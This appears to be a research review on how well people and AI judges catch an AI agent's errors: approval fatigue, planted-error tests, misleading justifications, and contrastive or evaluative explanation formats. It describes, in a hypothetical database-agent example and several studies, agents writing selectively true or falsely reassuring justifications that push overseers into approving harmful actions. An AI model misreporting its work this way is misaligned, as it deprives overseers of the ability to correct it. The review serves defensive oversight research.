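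The person who approves the action is often the one who wants the task done. Every refusal delays her work, so she has a reason to approve more readily even when she isn't tired. The evaluators at MIT Solve had no such stake in the proposals.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about the effects of months of use. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. If developers train agents on people's approvals, approving a harmful action without reading would reward it just as a careful approval rewards a good one.

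Mitchell and colleagues mostly argue a position and review other research, some of which tested automation bias or the loss of skills directly. In one study they cite, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced software developers supervising coding agents took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts would miss the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment that passed every test an evaluator wrote. Mitchell and colleagues rely on people's own reports to show that it is difficult to stay engaged while supervising agents. These reports suggest that approval fatigue exists, but they don't show how quickly false approvals rise with the number of requests.

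A rising approval rate could reflect either tiredness or justified trust, because someone who has watched an agent do fifty things well has good reason to trust it with the next one. A better test would place the same harmful request at random points in people's working day and compare how often they approve it. If false approvals rise during the day and fall after a break, tiredness is the likelier explanation, since a break doesn't erase what people have learned about the agent.

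Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses in the agent's work, training to recognise fatigue, and rotating the people who supervise. Rotation could reduce the effects of a long shift, but it would do little to help people catch rare errors, because the next person would see just as few of them.

### Testing reviewers

Most organisations can already see how often their reviewers override the AI, but this rate doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the reviewers catch. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who overrides it in 50 cases chosen at random has the same override rate as one who overrides it in exactly the 50 wrong cases, but catches only two or three of the errors. A falling override rate can mean either that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

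Review times have a similar weakness. A reviewer who approves a two-page justification after four seconds has not read it, but a long review may only mean that she read a persuasive text slowly or left her desk. In the MIT Solve experiment, narratives changed people's decisions without changing how long they took. A record of whether the engineer opened the query log would be more informative, although the dispute over mouse clicks shows that activity is also hard to interpret.

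Planted errors measure the false approval rate more directly. The organisation writes flawed proposals that resemble the AI's real mistakes, has the AI write a justification for each, and mixes them into the queue. It must ensure that no planted proposal is carried out, even if a reviewer approves it. It must also count how many sound proposals each reviewer rejects, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

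The result depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. If they are more obvious than the AI's real mistakes, reviewers will seem better at catching errors than they are. Okoone suggests also using errors that the model is known to have made. These are more realistic, but they leave out the mistakes that nobody has noticed. Reviewers may also recognise the planted cases by their style, or hear about them from colleagues.

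The test may underestimate how often reviewers normally approve flawed proposals. Planting errors makes flaws more common, and the research on rare targets suggests that people are stricter then. The same effect makes planted errors useful as training. In the 2007 experiments, short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold after targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

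Small samples limit these tests, as they do experiments. If the engineer reviews 40 requests a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, she will see only 20 planted errors in five weeks. That is too few to judge an individual, but a team of twenty would see 400 in the same time.

With that many, an organisation could test justifications and workload together. It could randomly withhold the justifications from half of the planted errors and half of a sample of sound proposals, place all of these cases at random points in the shift, and check whether the justifications' effect differs at the end of the shift.

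## Automatic tests for misleading justifications

Planting errors in a review queue takes weeks of a review team's time. A developer comparing many versions of a model, each with several formats of justification, needs a faster and cheaper test. Palta and colleagues report that the human ratings in their study of common-sense arguments cost $1,000, and a developer would have to pay for new ratings with every version. An AI judge avoids that expense. It can also rate the same output with and without its justification and have no memory of the first rating, whereas a person would remember it.

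Some automatic tests measure how a justification affects an AI judge's verdict. Others check whether its claims are true and supported by a source, whether it has any real connection to the output, or how much persuasive rhetoric it contains. The choice of test matters because a check for false claims or rhetoric would not flag the database agent's two sentences about the "legacy region" column, which were true and plainly worded but defended a harmful deletion.

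### The effect on an AI judge

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read both images and text. The judges saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions covered medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had written all 180 answers, of which 96 were incorrect and 84 correct. The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation:

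- A plain explanation gave ordinary reasons for the answer.
- A reasoning trace was the step-by-step text that GPT-5.4 mini wrote together with its answer.
- A persuasive explanation used one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts.
- A vacuous explanation used general phrases about "key visual elements" and could have accompanied any answer.
- A mismatched explanation was a reasoning trace for a different question on a similar subject.

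The vacuous and mismatched texts are controls. If they had raised approval as much as the others, the mere presence of text would have explained the effect. The study reports two rates:

correct rejection rate (CRR) = incorrect answers rejected ÷ all incorrect answers

incorrect rejection rate (IRR) = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers

A good judge has a high CRR and a low IRR. The false approval rate is 100% minus the CRR. Averaged over the 14 judges, the results were:

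| Explanation | CRR | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Plain explanations raised the false approval rate from 57.6% to 70.3%, and adding persuasive techniques did not raise it further. The judges' threshold for approval fell, while their average d′ did not clearly change. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so measuring accuracy alone would miss most of the harm. Vacuous explanations made judges slightly stricter, which suggests that an explanation has to support the particular answer to raise approval. Mismatched explanations made judges reject more than half of the correct answers, so judges were partly grading the explanation even though they were told to assess the answer.

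Knowing the subject did not fully protect the judges. For a separate set of 70 easy questions, GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered their average CRR from 84% to 77%.

This kind of test can fail if the developer picks an unrepresentative judge. With plain explanations, the CRR of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, while that of InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, fell from 41.7% to 10.4%. A developer who used only Gemini 3.1 Pro would have concluded that the explanations were harmless. The main experiment ran the commercial judges at their lowest available reasoning level, which may have made them easier to mislead. But when Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of incorrect answers.

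The judges in the electricity study by Lukassen and colleagues, where well-rated explanations did not improve accuracy, were also AI models. Their accuracy on the five tasks was:

| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with another week's explanation as a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
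| Learn from five earlier forecasts, then judge a new one | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Spot forecasts based on falsified data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. In the placebo task, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. The paper concludes that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. But the placebo's effect was not quite significant (p = 0.051), and in the first task, adding a real explanation to the same figures did not significantly raise confidence.

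The last task gives the clearest result. The researchers altered the recent consumption figures so that cold weeks followed unusually low use and warm weeks followed unusually high use. The forecasting program then made forecasts from the false figures, and a language model explained them as if they made sense. The explanations halved the share of bad forecasts that judges caught and raised the approval of genuine forecasts from 95.0% to 98.3%. Putting both rates into the signal detection formulas gives a d′ of 1.12 without explanations and 1.08 with them, while c falls from −1.08 to −1.58, which closely fits the definition of persuasive bias.

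These "users" were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same two models that wrote the explanations. They also had all the figures that the explanations put into words. The test could therefore miss a benefit for someone who can't interpret the figures. It could also miss moderate effects on the models themselves. In the first task, the data are compatible with the explanation multiplying the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.47 to 1.48.

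### Whether the claims are true

An automatic test can check each claim in a justification against the evidence instead of relying on a judge's overall impression. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with models that predict whether a picture will persuade people to do something, such as make coffee at home. GPT-6 Astra checked whether the picture supported the claims in each explanation.

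This check catches invented evidence but not a poor choice of true evidence. In one example, a model called a picture persuasive because it showed a coffee machine. The machine was there, but human raters had found the picture unpersuasive. Pointing to real evidence can even make judges less likely to reject a wrong answer. In an additional test by Cai and colleagues, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. The rate fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box that correctly located the object named in the answer, even though it was the wrong object.

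Other tests score the whole text. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, trained small models to detect misinformation and explain their verdicts. Another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rated each explanation's "misleadingness" from 1 (not misleading) to 5 (very misleading), based on how well the explanation matched the known truth about the claim. On a set of celebrity news stories, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the best score, 2.02, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got the worst, 2.61.

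The score's main weakness is that it doesn't separate being wrong from being convincing. An explanation that defends a wrong verdict will disagree with the truth whether or not anyone would believe it, and gpt-oss-120b also had the lowest accuracy on those stories. A model could improve its score by making fewer mistakes, even if its remaining mistakes became harder to spot. The rater had also written some of the explanations used to train the small models, so it may have favoured texts that resembled its own. Developers also need the true answer to compute the score, so they can use it on old cases but not on a new proposal whose soundness nobody knows.

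### Whether the justification fits the output

A true claim may still have nothing to do with why the model gave its answer, or may not support that answer. Wang and colleagues tested the support by removing one step of an explanation at a time:

contribution of a step = log P(answer, given the whole explanation) − log P(answer, given the explanation without that step)

P is the probability that a model assigns to the answer after reading the text. On average, about 43% of the steps in explanations for correct verdicts had a negative contribution, so removing one of them made the verdict more likely. The test can fail when two steps make the same point, because removing either one changes little and both seem useless. It also measures how the text affects a model that reads it, not what led the original model to its answer.

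To get closer to what a decision depends on, Lee and colleagues edited the part of the picture that an explanation relied on and measured whether the model's decision changed. Training on more varied explanations made the models' explanations better supported by the pictures and more consistent with their decisions, but it also made those decisions respond somewhat less to the edits. An explanation can therefore match a decision well without describing what the decision depended on.

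#### Right answers with wrong reasons

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models notice a bad reason for a correct answer. A model first answers a question correctly but gives a false reason and presents it as sound. The prompt's example is that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. In a separate prompt, the same model then sees the text and must say whether it gives the right answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. "Yes" counts as a pass. The researchers adjust the pass rate for guessing:

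adjusted score = (pass rate − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Chance is 50% here, so guessing gives a score of 0 and a perfect record gives 1. The ten models averaged 0.58, a pass rate of 79%. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, slightly below chance.

In a variant of the test that is closer to the agent's case, the model writes a correct answer with a key step missing from the reasoning, and then has to recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. The average score was −0.08. If models can't reliably recognise gaps they made on purpose, they are unlikely to notice that a 30-day log leaves out quarterly jobs.

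Since "yes" is always the passing answer, a model that says yes to everything would get a perfect score. The model may also write a "false" reason that is actually sound, in which case "no" is the correct reply but counts as a failure. A better version would mix sound and unsound reasons, confirm independently which are which, and ask the same question about all of them.

Passing also shows only that a model agrees with itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models that scored higher on the full set of consistency tests repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors had identified. This pattern appeared across the ten models, but not across medical concepts within one model. This is modest evidence against using self-agreement as a sign of reliability.

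#### Swapping the labels

AI judges also write justifications, and these can be rationalisations produced after the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested for this by changing information that should not matter. Judges compared two summaries of a document, which in most experiments were paraphrases of each other written by the same language model. The summaries had no labels, labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of program, the same labels swapped, or an uninformative badge. If a judge's verdict stays the same but its reasons change to suit the label, the reasons probably did not produce the verdict.

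With ordinary instructions, the five small judges' verdicts barely moved towards the swapped labels. But when the researchers first showed swapped labels and then revealed the original ones, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts. Some of these changes may have come from being asked twice, since there was apparently no comparison in which judges decided again without a change of labels. Making judges write down quoted evidence before choosing reduced the figure to 5–22%. It also made them declare far more ties, which is reasonable for near-identical summaries but may be less useful when one is better.

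The measures of the reasons themselves are less convincing. The researchers scored how closely a judge's wording followed the label, using a measure that would average about 0.5 if the two were unrelated. The highest score for any judge was about 0.43. The paper also reports that explanations changed by 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. Its formula gives 0.5 for unrelated texts and 1 for exact opposites, so a score of 0.75 would put two explanations for the same verdict halfway between unrelated and opposite, which is hard to believe. The researchers acknowledge that the results may depend on the scoring software, and they did not check the results with people or report margins of error.

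### Persuasive wording

Rhetoric is easy to score because the rater doesn't need the true answer or the evidence. Cai and colleagues had three models rate the explanations from 1 (neutral description) to 5 (mostly persuasive rhetoric). The raters agreed closely on which of the 41 techniques used the most rhetoric, but their ratings did not correlate with how much each technique lowered the CRR. Threats, rated highest, lowered it by 15.2 percentage points, and dense information, rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4.

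A rhetoric score would therefore not have identified the texts that misled these judges most. A model trained to lower this score might learn to sound neutral and still mislead people just as often.

### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

The best direct comparison of people and models comes from Palta and colleagues, who had 17 language models rate the same answers and arguments as people did. The arguments affected the models more in several ways. For example, supporting arguments raised people's ratings of wrong answers by about half a point on a five-point scale, and the models' ratings by nearly a full point.

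For a developer, the more important question is whether people and models agree on which format is best. One can compare the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers, where a larger gap means that the two are easier to tell apart:

| Argument shown | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| For the answer | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Against the answer | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
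| Both | 1.21 | 1.12 | 0.56 |

People and models both did best without arguments. Among the formats with arguments, supporting arguments gave people the smallest gap but gave both groups of models the largest. A developer who relied on the models would have chosen one-sided justifications over contrastive ones, while the human ratings favour contrastive ones. Models may therefore rank formats wrongly, but this result doesn't prove it, because the differences between the three formats were small for people and might be due to chance.

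An AI judge may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. In the study by Cai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and was also one of the 14 judges. Even without explanations, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers it had given unintentionally, the lowest rate of any judge. It rejected 80.3% of the wrong answers it had written on purpose for the easy questions, but developers need to find the unintentional errors. A judge from another company should help, but perhaps only partly, because leading models often make the same mistakes, according to research cited by Mancoridis and Hitzig.

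For the same reason, agreement among several AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases and agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, yet the best of them had a correlation of only 0.33 with the human ranking. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between AI judges and a legal expert, and this result is uncertain because it comes from only 30 documents. But no judge can match all the human raters when they disagree with one another, so a low correlation is partly due to the human ratings.

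To validate an AI judge, researchers would have to give people and the judge the same outputs in the same formats, including versions without a justification. The people should have the time and tools that real overseers have. The researchers would then calculate the false approval rate and d′ for each format, separately for the people and the judge, and compare the resulting rankings of the formats. They would need more than a handful of formats, because a judge that ranked four at random would match the human order exactly one time in 24, compared with one time in 720 for six. Splitting the people into two random halves and comparing their rankings would show how close a match to expect.

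The studies here did only parts of this. Cai and colleagues had four people rate the explanations in 60 items for readability and coherence, but the raters did not decide whether to accept the answers. Palta and colleagues came closer, but they collected plausibility ratings instead of approvals and did not give raters a realistic workload.

Researchers would also have to repeat the validation when the author model or the judge changes, and especially if developers use the judge's verdicts to train the author model. The verdicts then serve as a proxy reward, and the author model can learn to write justifications that pass the judge's test but still mislead people.

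## Putting the evidence against a recommendation in front of the overseer

Automatic tests may flag a misleading justification, but they don't give the overseer the information it left out. One remedy is to show the overseer the case against the output next to the case for it. How much this helps depends on how much of the contrary evidence she sees.

Suppose an engineer starts from even odds that it is safe to delete the "legacy region" column, and ten independent facts bear on the question. Four of the facts each double the odds that the deletion is safe, and the other six each halve them.

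| Facts she reads | Odds that the deletion is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2⁴ ÷ 2⁶ = 1/4 | 20% |
| The four favourable ones | 2⁴ = 16 | 94% |
| The four favourable ones and two contrary ones | 2⁴ ÷ 2² = 4 | 80% |
| Two favourable ones and three contrary ones | 2² ÷ 2³ = 1/2 | 33% |

Selecting which facts to include is enough to raise the overseer's estimate that the deletion is safe from 20% to 94%, even though every sentence is true. Adding two contrary facts makes the text look balanced but lowers her estimate only to 80%. She would have to read five of the six contrary facts before the deletion looked more likely to be unsafe than safe. The text in the last row is shorter than the one above it, but it misleads her much less because it keeps roughly the true proportion of favourable to contrary facts.

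If she knew there were ten facts and that the agent had left out only contrary ones, she could work back to 20%. But overseers rarely know how many facts there are.

Media researchers call this cherry-picking. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a German newspaper's report on a poll about the broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that only half of respondents found ARD's programmes balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but left out the 19% who thought they were conservative. Citing a 2024 study, the paper adds that readers often judge cherry-picking far less harshly than outright falsehood, so it is less risky for the writer.

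### Considering the opposite

The remedy has a precedent in a 1984 paper by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. They had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. Asking the participants whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result reduced this bias, but asking them to be fair and unbiased did not.

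In that experiment, readers had to think of objections themselves. A contrastive justification gives them some, which saves time and can include objections they would not have thought of, but they then depend on whoever wrote the justification.

### Giving the case for and the case against

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, and 16 people received each form of help. One group read ChatGPT's one-sided explanation of its verdict, and the verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Another group read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, side by side and without a verdict. A third read Wikipedia passages.

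*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested a similar format with answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each group had 25 participants, and each participant judged four right and four wrong answers by the model DeepSeek R1. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments.

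The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published averages. For the groups in the fact-checking study that saw no verdict, "accepted" means people reached the same answer as ChatGPT's one-sided explanation.

| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking: one-sided | 65% | 87% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Fact-checking: contrastive | 44% | 73% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
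| Fact-checking: Wikipedia passages | 46% | 79% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Exam problems: answer alone | 54% | 60% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Exam problems: one-sided | 58% | 74% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Exam problems: contrastive | 47% | 68% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Exam problems: model's full reasoning | 54% | 75% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In both studies, people shown contrastive justifications accepted fewer wrong outputs than people shown one-sided justifications, but also fewer right outputs. Both differences were statistically significant in the fact-checking study. In that study, people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones hardly changed, but their threshold for approval rose. Showing the contrary case seems only to have undone the leniency that a one-sided text produces.

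Whether this helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the fact-checking study, the contrastive format raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when the AI's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the verdict was right. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the format helps overall only when more than 40% of verdicts are wrong. If accepting a wrong verdict is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, that threshold falls to about 6%.

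People's comments suggest why the format worked at all. Many compared how convincing the two sides were. About 27% of the comments said that both sides supported the same answer, because ChatGPT could not make a real case for the wrong one. In one example, it argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that the planet has 14. A stronger model would probably leave fewer such clues. Even this older model sometimes argued well for the wrong side. For example, it defended a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by inventing a ranking for him.

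In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the model's full reasoning judged as accurately as those who saw the contrastive format (60.4% in both groups), and their d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the contrastive format improved that ability. The share of wrong answers accepted did fall from 58% to 47%, but that is only about 11 judgments in 100, which chance could produce, and the main text reports no significance tests.

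Two further results from the exam study suggest that contrastive explanations have drawbacks. People rated one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and contrastive ones 72%, so a developer who goes by user ratings might drop the better format. When people said they already knew the answer, they judged correctly 80% of the time with the answer alone but only 62% with arguments for and against. There were few such cases, but the result fits the earlier finding by Palta and colleagues that obviously right answers look less plausible when people see arguments against them.

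Researchers also use "contrastive" for explanations of why the AI chose one option rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which option a person would probably choose and explains why the AI's choice is different. In an experiment with 628 people, participants learned more about the task from these explanations than from ordinary ones, and their decisions were no less accurate. But these explanations still justify the AI's choice, so they don't give the overseer the case against that choice.

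### Counter-explanations when trust is high

If contrary evidence mainly makes people stricter, it should help most when they are too lenient. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, then decided again after seeing a simulated AI's advice and confidence. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

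Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then added a *counter-explanation*, one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, whenever trust was above 8. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. In these high-trust moments, people accepted 10–23% fewer wrong answers, depending on the setting, and their decisions became 8–20% more accurate. The sum of the error rates on wrong and right answers fell by 19–36%, so the gain on wrong answers apparently did not make people worse at judging right ones.

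This result is better than that of either contrastive test, and timing may be the reason. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less, and with an overconfident AI it left high-trust users worse off than showing none, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. The content of the counter-explanations may not account for all of the improvement, since in a separate experiment a ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, with no added text.

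An organisation could not easily copy this design, because it relied on people reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each person's decisions and the AI's accuracy, but found no method that reliably identified when trust was high or low. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas the engineer does not.

### Evidence without a recommendation

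A more radical design removes the recommendation. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described them to an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred Bluster. He argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster and encourages people to fixate on one option. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which resembles Prudence, for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore.

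Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea into practice with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(fact, if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The weights of independent facts add up. With logarithms to base 2, each favourable fact about the column has a weight of +1 and each contrary one has a weight of −1. The total is −2, which gives odds of 2⁻², or 1 to 4.

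In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, also without a prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
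|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Chose a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Hiding the prediction alone produced the whole reduction in wrong answers, but it also made people miss many right ones. Showing evidence on every option recovered most of that loss. People agreed with right predictions more often than wrong ones by 8 percentage points with the standard format and by 22 with the evaluative one. This suggests that the evaluative format made people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, as well as more reluctant to agree.

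*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Kornowicz scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

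| | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 0.230 | 52 |

The scores did not differ significantly, but the evaluative group had the worst average. Its members had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% opened both sides for every case.

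Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict, and the AI's error rate is probably an important one. In the house-price experiment, the evaluative format reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and agreement with right ones by about 7. These effects cancel out when 24% of predictions are wrong. Le and colleagues chose houses so that half the predictions were wrong, whereas Kornowicz's AI was wrong in 5 of 20 cases. Even if his participants had responded the same way, he should have expected little or no overall gain.

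The AI's recommendation in his study was also harder to improve on. It was a probability, such as 70%, so it already showed how unsure the AI was, and anyone who copied it would have scored about 0.178. His participants also had 20 personal characteristics to consider, compared with six features of a house, and only four cases to learn how to use the evidence. Having to click to see the evidence may have mattered too. People who saw it automatically did somewhat better, but that difference could be due to chance.

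*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, which Miller co-wrote, helps reconcile the two results. Its 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of words. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation alone lowered the threshold c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The threshold still fell by 0.21 when people saw a recommendation along with tools for exploring other interpretations. When people saw evidence but no recommendation, their threshold did not differ detectably from that of people working alone. None of the formats detectably changed d′ or overall accuracy. Withholding a recommendation may therefore keep an overseer's threshold from dropping but not make her more accurate, and whether that looks like a success could depend on the measure and the error rate.

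That protection takes time. People spent 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 with a bare recommendation. Over the engineer's forty requests, the difference would add up to 13 minutes. A request to delete a column is also itself a recommendation, so to use Miller's approach, the agent would have to present options such as keeping, archiving or deleting the column, with evidence for and against each. That seems reasonable for the few requests whose effects are hard to reverse, but not for all forty.

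*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) says that there are still few working versions of evaluative AI. It proposes ranking the options by the strength of the evidence for and against each, and letting people challenge any piece of that evidence. The ranking isn't meant to be a final decision, but people may well treat the top option as a recommendation, which would bring back the problem that evaluative AI was meant to solve.

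### When an objection makes the case more persuasive

Persuasion research suggests that a section of contrary evidence could make matters worse by making the recommendation more persuasive. In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared one-sided messages with messages that also mentioned opposing arguments. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than one-sided ones, but messages that only mentioned an objection were not.

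The database agent could exploit this by writing, "Some quarterly jobs do use old columns, but this one's name shows that it is out of use." That seems to answer the engineer's main worry, although the name doesn't prove that the column is out of use. She may also take the admission as candour and assume there are no other objections. In the ten-fact example, she might then end up above 80%, even after reading two contrary facts.

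The experiments on AI advice are somewhat reassuring. In the tests by Si and Palod and their colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong outputs when they saw both sides. The counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* resembled O'Keefe's two-sided messages more closely, because they could restate the AI's answer and a reason for it before raising doubts. They still reduced overreliance, perhaps because the doubts came last and went unanswered.

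However, banning all replies would go too far. If the agent has searched every scheduled job and found none that uses the column, the engineer needs to know that. A reasonable compromise is to allow a reply only when it adds evidence she can check.

### When the system doesn't know what is wrong

A system that has made a mistake may not have the best evidence against its answer. The agent looked at 30 days of queries and never came across the tax report. If someone asks it for reasons against the deletion, it may write that "unforeseen dependencies may exist", which is true of almost any deletion.

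Weight of evidence has the same limitation, because the contrary evidence comes from the model that made the prediction. For one expensive house, all the model's evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. In a follow-up experiment by Le and colleagues, everyone who saw this evidence chose the medium price.

*Adjust for Trust* illustrates the problem with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became the recommendation. When a user's trust was high, the system looked for a run that had reached the other answer and showed its reasoning as the counter-explanation. With this method, high-trust users accepted 42% of wrong answers, down from 56%. But when all ten runs agreed, the system had no counter-explanation to show, so the method fails most often on the errors that the model makes most consistently.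 For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, and the runs are independent, all ten will agree on it about 60% of the time.

Some omissions involve evidence the agent has already seen, though. The write-ups in Epoch AI's test played down or left out reruns that the models had acknowledged in their transcripts, and a required section on contrary evidence might have revealed them. An agent that hasn't found the tax report can still state that it did not search the scheduled jobs. The agent, a separate system or a person would have to search those jobs to find the report. A separate system could also argue against the agent before a judge, as in debate.

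### Rules for order, prominence and authorship

Some of the following rules have experimental support, while others are inferences that nobody in these studies tested directly.

| | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Put the contrary evidence beside the case for the output or after it, and don't let an unsupported reply have the last word. | Untested as a rule. Si and colleagues put the two cases side by side but did not compare different orders. |
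| Order | For rare, high-stakes decisions, show evidence on every option before any recommendation, or instead of one. | Tested without a recommendation, with mixed results. Le and colleagues found a benefit and Kornowicz did not. |
| Prominence | Keep favourable and contrary facts in proportion to their number and strength, instead of adding a token objection. | Untested. It follows from the arithmetic of the ten facts. |
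| Prominence | Save extra warnings for moments when the overseer is likely to be too trusting. | Tested by Srinivasan and Thomason with laypeople and doctors, but only with self-reported trust. |
| Prominence | Show the contrary evidence without requiring a click. | Partly tested. Many of Kornowicz's participants did not always open it, but showing it automatically did not significantly improve their estimates. |
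| Authorship | Have a separate system or person look for contrary evidence, using sources that the first system did not check. | Untested. Palod and colleagues used a second model but did not compare it with the first. |
| Authorship | Make the original system list the relevant checks it did not carry out. | Untested. |

For the "legacy region" column, a justification that followed these rules might read: "In favour: no query has read this column in 30 days, and deleting it would shorten the nightly backup by eleven minutes. Against: the finance team's reports use the orders table, and some of them run only once a quarter. Not checked: scheduled jobs." The engineer still wouldn't know about the tax report, but she would know to check the finance team's quarterly reports and the scheduled jobs.

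## Stating uncertainty in a justification

The line "Not checked: scheduled jobs" points the engineer to one doubt about one request. With forty requests and time for three searches, she also needs to know which requests are most doubtful. An agent could help by stating how sure it is of each one. This works only if the outputs it says it is less sure of are wrong more often, and if the overseer responds by checking or refusing them.

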